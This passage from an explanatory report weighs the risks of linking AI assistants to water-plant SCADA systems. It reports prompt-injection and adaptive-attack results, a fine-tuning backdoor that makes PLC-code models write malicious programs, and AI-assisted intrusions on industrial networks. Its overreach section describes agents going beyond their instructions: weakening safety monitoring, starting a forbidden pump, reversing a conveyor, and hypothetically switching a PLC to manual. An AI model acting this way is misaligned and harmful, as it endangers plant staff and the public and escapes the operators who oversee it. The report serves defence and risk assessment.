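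Newer models resist similar attacks better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results from a benchmark in which Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks from its competitions against models that hadn't taken part. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
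| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 0.0% on the scenarios with specialised tools. That is the most encouraging result for a SCADA connector, although it covers only attacks that already existed.

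Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and then, in November, Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77%. Indirect attacks on two other versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded 3.32% and 2.94% of the time. OpenAI used its own test environments, so these figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

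### Many attempts at a low rate

An attacker can try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, 100 attempts give about a 10% chance, and it takes about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. At Opus 5's rate of 0.4% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be 5.8%, but the measured rate was 4.8%. One likely reason is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others, so failures tend to recur in the same ones. Even so, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, and they saw no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

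Once an attacker finds a text that works, the average success rate no longer applies. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had fooled Claude and GPT models on those same models, at least half worked again. An attacker could also search for such a text privately. If a plant uses a public model and an off-the-shelf connector, the attacker can build a copy of that setup and test texts on it, much as veganmosfet did, before emailing the plant.

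That copy would be imperfect. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points help a plant that keeps its configuration private and monitors what its agents read, but they don't help much if the attacker is a contractor who knows the system.

### How defences fare when attackers adapt

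A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail against new ones designed to defeat it. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) showed this for eight defences. These included adding warnings to the model's instructions, putting markers around tool results, using a separate detector, and training the model on examples of attacks. On one model, such training cut the attacks' success rate from 56% to 12%.

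The researchers then designed attacks with full access to the model and the defence, and the success rate rose above 50% in every case. One detector, which had caught 61% of the original attacks, caught only 1% to 10% of the new ones, depending on the model. The models tested were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and are now well out of date.

Much stronger models show the same pattern. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that practises on a set of 40 coding tasks and then gets 200 attempts at each. An earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.3% of attempts. A version that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks succeeded in 56.9% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.9% against Opus 5.

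Anthropic's main defence against this is probes, which inspect the result of each tool call for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded on Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%. But at least one attempt still succeeded on 36 of the 40 tasks, down from 38. Probes therefore help a plant most if it can detect a failed attempt and block the attacker before the next attempt.

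Anthropic describes this as a stress test because the attacker trains on the same tasks that it later faces. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came on requests that a safety filter had diverted to an older model, Opus 4.8. None of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A plant that chooses a model for its resistance to injection therefore needs to know whether another model will answer some of its requests.

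Combining two defences can work better. In a test of agents that browse the web, Anthropic combined its probes with a second filter that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The share of attacks on Fable 5.1 that succeeded fell from 2.6% with neither defence to zero with both, across all 110 scenarios. However, the attackers had developed those attacks against an older model and didn't adapt them to the two defences.

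More capable models aren't necessarily better at resisting attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance. How the developer trained the model seemed to matter more. When the researchers replayed successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

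The choice of model can also create a conflict between keeping plant data private and resisting attacks. Running an open-weight model on a local server, as one Ignition user suggested, avoids sending plant data to an outside company. But in the same replay, 53% of the attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, compared with 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Both models are now old, so a plant would need to test current ones before accepting that trade-off.

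A more basic difficulty is that agents often need to act on what they read. Wang and colleagues call tasks that require this context-dependent, and found that existing benchmarks mostly leave them out. At the waterworks, an engineer might ask the assistant to follow the start-up procedure in the pump manual, or to start pump 2 if the maintenance ticket shows that the repair is finished. A defence that makes the model ignore instructions in documents would stop it from doing either job.

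Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks of this kind, and none combined strong security with usefulness and speed. Some needed up to three times as much computing as the original system, and some refused so early that the agent couldn't complete complex tasks. Filters that worked only on the text needed little computing but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

veganmosfet recommends removing every write tool from the connector and disabling tag writes in the SCADA system itself. An injected instruction then can't start a pump through that connector, whichever model reads it. It could still make the assistant report that a failed pump is ready to run, and an operator who believed the report could send the command by hand.

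## What else does the connection expose to an attacker?

Even if prompt injection never succeeds, connecting an assistant to a waterworks' SCADA system gives an attacker other things to exploit. The connection adds a network path into the plant, a stored login, a searchable collection of plant documents and a model that somebody else trained.

### A new path into the plant

Suppose the waterworks' SCADA server at first accepts connections only from the HMI and one engineering computer in the same building. The engineer then installs a connector to an assistant whose model runs in an AI provider's cloud. A request to start pump 2 now passes through several more places, and anyone who controls one of them can interfere with it.

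| Part of the new path | Who runs it | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's account with the assistant | The waterworks | Ask the assistant to read or write tags |
| The AI provider's service | An outside company | Read the plant data in each request, and return tool requests that the model never produced |
| The runner | The waterworks or a software vendor | Send the connector any request it accepts |
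| The connector | The waterworks | Use its connection to the SCADA server directly |

An intruder who breaks into the provider, the runner or the connector doesn't have to manipulate the model, so the model's resistance to injection offers no protection there. A large AI provider probably guards its servers better than a small waterworks guards its office, so the engineer's account and the computer that runs the agent are the likelier ways in. Running the model on a local server removes the provider as a way in but leaves the others.

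A gateway that only makes outgoing connections, such as TruOptim's, hides the plant from anyone scanning the internet. But if the gateway has write tools, whoever controls the cloud end can still send commands to the plant through it.

Attackers already search the internet for poorly protected PLCs, according to the US government advisory *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). The agencies add that owners who give outside contractors remote access may not realise that their systems are exposed. A company that maintains an AI connector remotely would be one more such contractor.

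The agencies urge owners to keep PLCs off the internet. Where appropriate, they recommend sending historian data through unidirectional gateways, which let data out of the plant but not in. A cloud model that received its data this way could still warn that the tank was filling too slowly, but neither the model nor an intruder who had taken over the AI service could start a pump.

### The connector's login

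The connector has to log in to the SCADA server, so the engineer stores a password, certificate or other credential on the computer that runs the connector. An attacker who copies the credential and can reach the server can send commands from ordinary software. Those commands don't go through the model, so the approval box in the chat window never appears.

For the same reason, leaving the write tool out of the connector offers limited protection. It restricts what the model can request, but anyone who steals the credential can still write to the SCADA system if the connector's account has write access. The waterworks would also have to make the account read-only on the SCADA server. Disabling tag writes in the SCADA system itself, as veganmosfet advises, covers this case.

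An attacker with one login can reach a lot of equipment. Booz Allen, a US consultancy, had AI models attack a test plant in its laboratory. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that one model found a SCADA gateway with live, authenticated sessions to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. An intruder on that gateway could command the PLCs and falsify what operators saw on their screens at the same time. A connector that linked a language model to a whole water network would concentrate access in the same way, although the gateway in this test was not such a connector.

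Booz Allen's *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (2026) discusses zero trust, an approach in which no device or account gets access merely because it is inside the network. For a connector, this would mean an account limited to the tags its job requires. If an assistant explains alarms at one tank, its login shouldn't work at any other site.

An attacker who steals the connector's login may also be hard to notice. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA list signs of an intruder that include writes outside planned maintenance, activity at odd hours, and patterns that look scripted rather than human. An agent doing its normal job could produce all of these. If each one triggered an alert, staff would be tempted to exclude the connector from monitoring, which would also hide the attacker.

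Unusual activity is easier to spot when the assistant has a narrow job. If it reads the same 40 tags at six every morning, a write at midnight stands out. A general assistant that answers whatever an engineer asks has no routine to compare against. The agencies' list also includes configuration changes with no matching work order, which staff can check for whether a person or an agent made the change.

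### Drawings, tag lists and histories in one place

An assistant needs information about a plant to explain it, so the installer gives it tag lists, drawings, procedures, alarm histories and maintenance records, often with software that searches them. Without an assistant, this material may be scattered across several systems, and staff may know some things that aren't written down anywhere.

An intruder who reaches the waterworks' PLC over plain Modbus sees numbered coils. The assistant's documents would show which coil runs which pump, that a fill normally stops at 85%, and that nothing refills the tank automatically while the PLC is in manual. The historian data might show how long operators take to respond to an alarm at night. The intruder could learn all of this by asking the assistant, without writing to any tag.

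The five agencies believe that the attackers in the Siemens campaign are using read access to understand their targets and prepare for later writes. A read-only connector is safer than one that can write, but the information it exposes can still help somebody plan an attack through another route.

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and CISA, advises owners to manage the security of OT data and the role of vendors. These are linked when the model runs in the cloud, because the provider receives a copy of whatever the search software retrieves. A theft from the provider could then expose plant documents even if nobody had entered the plant's network.

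### The model's supply chain

A waterworks that buys an assistant depends on the company that trained the model, the programmers who maintain the software around it, and anyone who can alter the model or software before it arrives. Chu lists the trained model, its software packages, its prompt templates and its training data as separate places where an attacker could interfere. For example, an attacker might publish a package whose name resembles a popular one, or take over the account of a programmer who maintains the popular package. Chu compares this to the SolarWinds and XZ Utils attacks, in which attackers hid malicious code in software that many organisations trusted.

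Some agents also install "skills", add-ons that other users share in public registries. Chu cites a demonstration that one malicious skill can spread to every agent that installs skills automatically. A common security check compares a file's digital fingerprint with the one its author published. A malicious skill would pass this check because the file is exactly what its author published.

A vendor may adapt a general model to a specialised job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. According to research that Chu cites, fine-tuning can degrade a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. If a vendor fine-tunes a model on pump manuals, the original model's results on injection tests may no longer apply, so the vendor would need to repeat the tests.

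Fine-tuning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* (An, Xiaoxia and colleagues, 2026) describes STBack, an attack that plants backdoors in models that write PLC programs. The researchers designed six patterns of malicious logic specific to PLCs and used an automated, three-stage process to make the resulting programs harder to detect. They then fine-tuned models on requests containing the trigger, each paired with a malicious program as the reply. The trigger fitted the meaning of the request, so it looked harmless.

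The attack succeeded 82.92% of the time on average across several models. The malicious programs were more than 95% similar in meaning to harmless ones and passed quality checks. The researchers also found existing defences ineffective against the trigger.

A program can be highly similar to a correct one and still be unsafe. If the waterworks asks for a program that stops the pumps at 85% and a backdoored model writes 98%, only one number is wrong, and the program runs without errors. An engineer could catch that mistake by simulating a fill and checking where the pumps stop, but this test could miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Tests run on the model before buying it could also miss the backdoor if they never include the trigger.

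To use STBack, an attacker first has to alter the model. This is probably easier with a specialised model on a public download site than with a commercial product, although the buyer of a commercial product has to trust its maker's controls. An and colleagues mention Siemens' industrial copilots as examples of products that write PLC code. They planted the backdoors in models they had fine-tuned themselves, so their results aren't evidence that any product on sale contains a backdoor.

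### Attackers who bring their own AI

News of an "AI attack" on infrastructure can refer to two things. An attacker may use AI to write tools and explore a victim's network, which threatens every plant, including those with no AI of their own. Or an attacker may take over a model that the plant has connected to its SCADA system. Most recorded incidents are of the first kind. The evidence described so far for the second comes from tests on mock-ups, such as veganmosfet's.

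An attacker used AI against a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area, as part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. *AI in the Breach*, a report by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped to investigate, describes how the attacker entered the utility's office network in January and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked plant data to office systems and identified it as a possible way into the OT network, although the attacker had given it no information about industrial systems. Claude's attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker breached the OT network.

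Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. The techniques were already public, and Dragos saw no new capability specific to industrial systems. AI mainly reduced the time and knowledge the attacker needed. The attacker showed no meaningful understanding of OT, yet Claude identified the server within hours of gaining access to the office network.

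Like a connector, that server joined plant data to the office network, and it had a single-password login. A utility that puts a connector on its office network adds another target of this kind.

The attacker also used another model, GPT-4.1, to analyse and summarise material from the breached systems. OpenAI, which has banned the accounts, confirmed this in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. An intruder can therefore use a model to organise stolen documents even if the plant never gathered them in one place. The plant's own collection would still save the intruder the work of finding and copying them all.

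The NSA released the advisory on Siemens PLCs (NSA, 2026), numbered AA26-231A (Paganini, 2026, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*), on 19 August. The attackers used AI-generated scripts that posed as legitimate monitoring tools and could read and write PLC data. Their targets included energy, water, chemical and food plants, and the list of affected PLCs includes some made for safety functions. The activity has mainly been reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*.

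A connector could make this disguise more effective. An unfamiliar monitoring script is suspicious in a plant where only the SCADA software communicates with the PLCs, but if engineers regularly add AI-written scripts, it may look like one of theirs.

Neither the Dragos account nor the advisory describes a victim that had connected a model to its own controls. This is limited reassurance, because many products that make such connections are new. A write from a hijacked connector could also look like a normal command in the log, because it would come from an authorised account.

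### The expertise an attack used to need

Deliberate physical damage has usually required detailed knowledge of the target. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while its operators saw normal readings. Triton, discovered in 2017, reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant and caused a shutdown. Zhou and colleagues note that attackers with access to controls have historically needed substantial preparation for each target to produce a planned physical outcome. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort involved have often discouraged hackers, and that AI now makes the work easier for both attackers and defenders.

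Booz Allen's tests suggest that this obstacle has become much smaller. Its test plant imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, real PLCs, a SCADA system and a robotic arm. Booz Allen gave the AI models the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents. According to Pogorelec, they met all eight objectives Booz Allen had set, and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it. One run went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before any physical action.

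The models also recovered from mistakes. In the SCADA test, one of them edited the wrong version of the operators' screens, found that nothing had changed, and eventually took over the control room's display. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models. One controller initially rejected an order to stop, and in one run a local setting kept a model from starting a motor remotely, but the models often found another way. They relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A plant can change default passwords quickly, but replacing insecure protocols takes much longer.

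Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this threat. According to ExecutiveBiz, the company introduced a product for misleading AI attackers alongside a separate report on what they can do. Reaching every objective in a laboratory also doesn't show how reliably an attack would work.

PLCBench, the study by Zhou and colleagues, measured reliability more directly. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to simulated processes, such as water tanks and heating systems, and told AI agents to bring each process into a harmful state and hold it there. The agents had network access to the PLC and a description of the process, but had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which of its values mattered. Five models made 48 runs each, with up to 100 actions per run.

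| Furthest stages of an attack | Runs that got there, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 |
| Read valid data | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Almost all the failures came at two points. In 98 runs, the agent never got a valid reading from the PLC. In another 62, it changed a relevant value but couldn't hold the process in the harmful state long enough. Only five runs failed between those points, partly because the researchers had deliberately left the PLCs writable.

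OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while each of the other four models succeeded in between 5 and 15. Eight of GPT 5.5's ten failures came before it had changed a relevant value, so getting usable access was most of the difficulty for the strongest model in the study. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

The PLCs' own protective logic didn't prevent every attack. Some harmful states were just short of the limit that triggered protection, and others involved combinations of values that no single limit covered. The example tank has a similar gap between 85% and 95%, where it is fuller than it should be but the level switch does nothing.

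### What a hijacked connector would add

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of easier access, though not with a connector. They put the same four processes on a software PLC that used one common protocol, so the agents no longer had to deal with four different makers' systems. The agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and reached the full harmful state in 30 (50%), compared with 31.3% of runs on the real PLCs. The difference came from easier access, because once an agent had changed a relevant value, it was no more likely to reach the harmful state on the software PLC than on the real ones.

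The researchers repeated 90 runs with richer process data, including extra measurements, the state of the control loops and summaries of recent behaviour. Among the runs in which the agent changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89). The extra data made no difference to access, since the agents had obtained valid readings in every run without it. This comparison covered only two of the PLCs and three of the processes.

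These results suggest, though they don't test this directly, that a hijacked connector would give attackers both the access and the process knowledge they often lack. The connector already communicates with the plant's equipment and has a valid login, so it would remove the obstacle that caused the 98 early failures. Its tag descriptions, drawings and histories would supply the process knowledge, and might contain more of it than the agents had in PLCBench. That knowledge wouldn't guarantee success, since 32 of the 89 runs with richer data made a relevant write but still fell short.

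The size of the advantage would depend on the connector's permissions. The agents in PLCBench could try to change any value the PLC exposed, while an intruder limited to a connector with three writable tags could change only those three. A connector that exposes every tool in a project, as Inductive Automation's sample configuration does, could offer much more. In a real plant, operators might also notice the attack and intervene. PLCBench included no operators and, because its processes were simulated, didn't measure equipment damage.

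Zhou and colleagues recommend separating access to detailed monitoring data from write permission, so that people who need the data aren't automatically able to change the process. The same rule suits many assistants. An assistant explaining why the waterworks' tank is low needs the level, the state of the pumps and the alarm history, all of which it can read through an account that can't start a pump.

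## How often does a model get a command wrong when nobody is attacking?

A connector with write access can cause trouble without an attacker, because the model may misread an ordinary instruction. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg connected five models to a Siemens PLC through OPC UA and gave each model the same 50 commands. The models carried out 90% to 98% of them correctly.

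### Fifty commands to a Siemens PLC

The models could change four values on the PLC: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Of their three tools, one read a value, one set it to a new value, and one changed it by an amount or a percentage, so that ordinary software did the arithmetic.

Another model, GPT-5 Chat, wrote the commands, and the researchers reviewed them. The commands are worded like clipped speech, such as "Add +10 speed and +5°C", but the models received them as text. Thirty commands changed one or two values, and 20 changed three or four. A model got credit for a command only if every value ended up right, and it got none if it asked a question instead of acting.

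| Model | Correct out of 50 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | Two sign errors, one of them with a repeated tool call |
| GPT-5 mini | 49 | Asked for confirmation once |
| GPT-5 nano | 48 | Misread the verb twice |
| gpt-oss 20B (open-weight) | 45 | Four sign errors, one misused tool |
| Qwen3 32B (open-weight) | 45 | Three sign errors, two repeated tool calls |

Nine of the 15 failures were sign errors, mostly a missing minus sign. When told to reduce the speed by 10, GPT-5 passed the tool "10" instead of "-10", which raised the speed by 10. Qwen3 called the tool twice when told to increase the speed by 20, which raised it by 40. GPT-5 nano treated "Drop motorspeed 5" as an instruction to set the speed to 5, and gpt-oss responded to "Adjust motorspeed to 30" by adding 30.

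At the waterworks, an operator might ask the model to lower the tank's stop level by 5 points, from 85% to 80%. If the model got the sign wrong, it would raise the stop level to 90% instead. The PLC would accept that value, and the level switch wouldn't react because it trips only at 95%. Every automatic fill would then end 10 points higher than the operator wanted.

GPT-5 mini made no wrong changes in 50 commands. Its one failure was to ask about an unclear command, which would be harmless in a plant because asking is the right response.

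The failures also clustered, with four of the five models getting command 48 wrong. If the models failed independently at their measured rates, the chance of those four all failing on a given command would be about 1 in 125,000. Some wordings are evidently hard for many models, so using a second model to check the first would catch fewer mistakes than their separate error rates suggest.

The researchers then moved the design to a working machine with a robot arm that sprays polymer onto bundles of cable. Operators spoke to it, mostly in German, and a small Qwen model on a local computer chose the tool calls. When asked to start with 20% more speed, the model raised the speed setting and then wrote "Apply Coating" to a value that the PLC reads as the signal to start a sequence. Hofmann and colleagues give no accuracy figure for this machine. Speech recognition can also introduce errors, for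 example by turning "fifteen" into "fifty".

### What 50 commands can establish

GPT-5's score of 48 out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 99.5% for its true accuracy. For the open-weight models, which scored 45 out of 50, the interval is about 78% to 97%. These ranges overlap so much that the test doesn't establish that GPT-5 is more accurate.

Small error rates add up over a shift, just as small success rates do over repeated attacks. At a 4% error rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one error in 25 independent commands. That chance would be about 12% or 97% at the two ends of GPT-5's interval.

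An operator who habitually uses a phrase that the model misreads would see the same error repeatedly, while a colleague might see none. It would take about 300 commands in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000, and safety functions have to meet even stricter limits.

None of these figures applies directly to a plant today. The GPT-5 models date from August 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations since, which may drop fewer minus signs. But a real SCADA system can have thousands of tags, many with similar names, and its operators give commands while alarms sound and the process changes. People mistype numbers too, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to make the same 50 changes on a touchscreen, so it is unknown whether the models were less accurate than the interface they would replace.

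### Newer models on harder tasks

Studies from 2026 cover tasks closer to an operator's job. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested models as supervisors of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used to compare control methods. The models could adjust set points, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, or run approved procedures, but couldn't move valves directly. Claude Sonnet 5 at two levels of reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each ran 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours.

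Only 3 of the 156 episodes ended in a trip, an automatic emergency shutdown, compared with 15 of 39 under basic control alone. However, the plant's full conventional control system had no trips, and a simple script with nine fixed rules also had none. The conventional system produced 1,123 cubic metres per episode, more than the models' 987 to 1,058.

The models were much better than the script at working out what had gone wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort ended with the right diagnosis in 26 of 39 episodes, and the script in 3. Conditions were favourable because the models could try out each action in a simulator that no real plant has, one with the plant's exact state and the disturbance under way.

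Unusual events are harder for models than routine ones. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) gave models 100 test cases from a laboratory production line. GPT-4o, now an old model, chose the right command in every routine case but in only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. It scored 81% overall because about two-thirds of the cases were routine.

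The weak result matters more because a plant would want a model mainly for the exceptions. Conventional PLC programs already handle routine cases more reliably than a model does, as Xia acknowledges. After fine-tuning on examples from the production line, GPT-4o got all 100 cases right, but fine-tuning needs representative training data, and a plant has few examples of rare events.

The most recent models also perform poorly at diagnosis. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, data from 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process and asked them to classify each run as normal operation or one of five faults.

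| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 64.7% |
| Models that also saw a specialised program's answer | 77.4% |
| The specialised program alone | 83.3% |
| A perfect choice between the model's and the program's answers | 92.8% |

The models did better with the program's help but still worse than the program alone, mostly because they often failed to follow its correct advice. In 295 cases the program was right and the model's own answer was wrong, and in 140 of those the final answer stayed wrong.

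Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the program's corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of them, but it also gave up three-quarters of its own correct answers when the program was wrong. A plant that adds a model on top of good diagnostic software could therefore get worse diagnoses than the software gave on its own.

Kim chose a program that made enough mistakes for the comparison to be informative, so the gap may differ elsewhere. More reasoning raised the accuracy of four of the models working alone by about 5 points, but did not clearly close the gap with the program.

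Results on electricity grids vary just as much. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), each model had ten sessions studying how a grid responds to sudden faults, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four agents generally did well on three planning tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed the fewest steps but missed a critical line failure, so a quick answer may mean that the agent skipped a case it should have checked.

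### Invented facts, bad arithmetic and changing answers

A language model can respond to something that hasn't happened. In one of Alhazmi's episodes, GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a change in the composition of the plant's feed and switched on the right control loop. About half an hour later it changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which hadn't occurred. It adjusted set points in response, and the level in one vessel rose until the plant tripped some 15 hours later.

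Arithmetic errors can be harder to spot, because the numbers around them may be right. Rojas and colleagues gave GPT-4o a textbook problem about three electrical loads. The model correctly calculated the active power, which does useful work, as 900 watts, and the apparent power, which the wires have to carry, as 913.2 volt-amperes. Reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work, follows from those two numbers:

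√(913.2² − 900²) ≈ 154.7 var

GPT-4o gave 100 var. When the prompt included two solved examples, it got 154.7.

Newer models make larger errors as problems get bigger. When GPT-5.5 calculated power flows without a solver, its average error per line was about 3 megawatts on a grid with 14 connection points and 99 megawatts on a grid with 118. When a solver did the calculation, the error was below 0.003 megawatts on both grids, but a solver can't correct a model that gives it the wrong problem.

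A model's answers to the same input can vary even when its randomness setting is zero, so Kim sent every prompt twice. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, one model succeeded in seven of ten sessions with identical inputs, so an engineer who tried it once would probably have concluded that it worked.

Behaviour can change permanently when a provider updates a model or a plant replaces it. Hofmann and colleagues used dated versions of the GPT-5 models, which keeps a test repeatable for as long as the provider offers them. Fine-tuning can also have side effects. In Xia's tests, it raised one Mistral model's score on routine cases from 34% to 61% but lowered its score on exceptions from 19% to 9%. A plant would therefore need to repeat its own tests, including those for unusual cases, after every change of model, much as it would after changing a PLC program.

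### Slow answers and lost connections

A correct command can still arrive too late. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that had to recover simulated equipment from faults such as a clogged pipe or a weakening pump. The agents ran on two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each call to a model took 2 to 3 seconds, but a complete recovery took 33 to 52 seconds on average, because the system also had to retrieve plant data, simulate the proposed action and check the result.

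| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Limit for certain protection messages in a substation | 3 milliseconds |
| One scan of a typical PLC program | About 10 milliseconds |
| One model call (Vyas and colleagues) | 2 to 3 seconds |
| An agent schedules car charging with a solver (Rojas and colleagues) | About 30 seconds |
| An agent system completes a recovery (Vyas and colleagues) | 33 to 52 seconds |
| The example tank rises from 85% to 95% with both pumps on | 5 minutes |

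Vyas and colleagues rule out processes with hard real-time deadlines, but supervising the tank allows more time. The level rises by less than 2 points during a 52-second recovery, so an agent that noticed the pumps running past 85% would have time to stop them.

Some of the delay comes from using ordinary language. In the car-charging test, the solver took less than a second when the researchers called it directly. The agent took 30 seconds because it also had to interpret the request, call tools and explain the answer. That may be acceptable for planning tomorrow's charging, but less so when an operator is waiting to respond to an alarm.

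Alhazmi's plant simulation assumed a fixed delay of 3 minutes for every decision, however long the model took. The trip counts therefore don't include any harm from unusually slow replies.

A cloud model may also fail to reply. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and the plant's own internet connection can also fail. These failures may be more likely when the plant is already in trouble, because a storm that damages pumps or power lines can also cut the connection. Running the model on site avoids the need for an internet connection, but the local server can still break down.

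The effect of a lost connection depends on the PLC's mode, as it does with a lost radio link. In automatic mode, the waterworks loses only the assistant's explanations. In manual mode, pumps that an agent started before the connection failed keep running until the level switch trips.

If the connection fails while the pumps are off, nothing refills the tank until an operator intervenes. Vyas and colleagues say industrial use would need models hosted at the plant and a deterministic fallback, meaning fixed logic that takes over when the agents don't find an acceptable plan in time.

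### Doing more than the task requires

An agent can also overreach, meaning it goes beyond its instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Tests of industrial agents have found milder cases of overreach.

In 60 of Alhazmi's 156 episodes, the right decision was to leave the plant alone. The models were prompted to hold back when a disturbance would correct itself, and they received a six-hour forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. They intervened anyway in 40 of the 60. The nine-rule script intervened in 4 of its 15 episodes of this kind, and conventional control intervened in none.

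Thirty-nine of those 40 interventions didn't trip the plant. In the other, GLM-5.2 made five changes during a disturbance that basic control would have handled, and together they drained a vessel until the plant shut down. Software had checked each change before it took effect, but only one at a time, so it didn't detect that the changes were dangerous in combination.

Vyas and colleagues saw a simpler form of overreach. When a pump was weakening, GPT-4o-mini switched on everything the recovery plan required, but it often also started the main pump, which the plan didn't allow. Of its 184 activations in that scenario, 71 were outside the plan. GPT-4.1-mini made no such errors in the same tests, so a better model may reduce the problem.

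An unnecessary action can come with a sensible-sounding reason. In one of Xia's test cases, a conveyor failed to move forward, and the correct response was to alert the supervisor. The model instead ran the conveyor backwards, with the explanation that this might clear a jam. The explanation scored 3 out of 5 for plausibility. On a real production line, reversing the conveyor could have injured a technician who was clearing a jam by hand.

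An agent at the waterworks has a similar opportunity. Suppose the PLC is in automatic mode, the tank is at 60%, and an operator asks the agent to fill it by six o'clock. The agent sends a start command, but the PLC cancels it because a fill begins only when the level falls to 40%. If the agent can also write the mode tag, it might switch the PLC to manual and try again. This time the pumps start and the tank fills. But unless somebody switches the PLC back to automatic, it won't start the next fill when the level reaches 40%.

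## Can a human operator be relied on to catch a bad recommendation?

Operators will catch some bad recommendations, but people in experiments have accepted a large share of them. Suppose the agent with orders to fill the tank by six o'clock must ask the operator before it writes to the PLC. The PLC is in automatic mode, the tank is at 60%, and the operator sees the question "Switch tank 1 to manual?" The right answer is no, because in manual mode the tank would stop refilling automatically.

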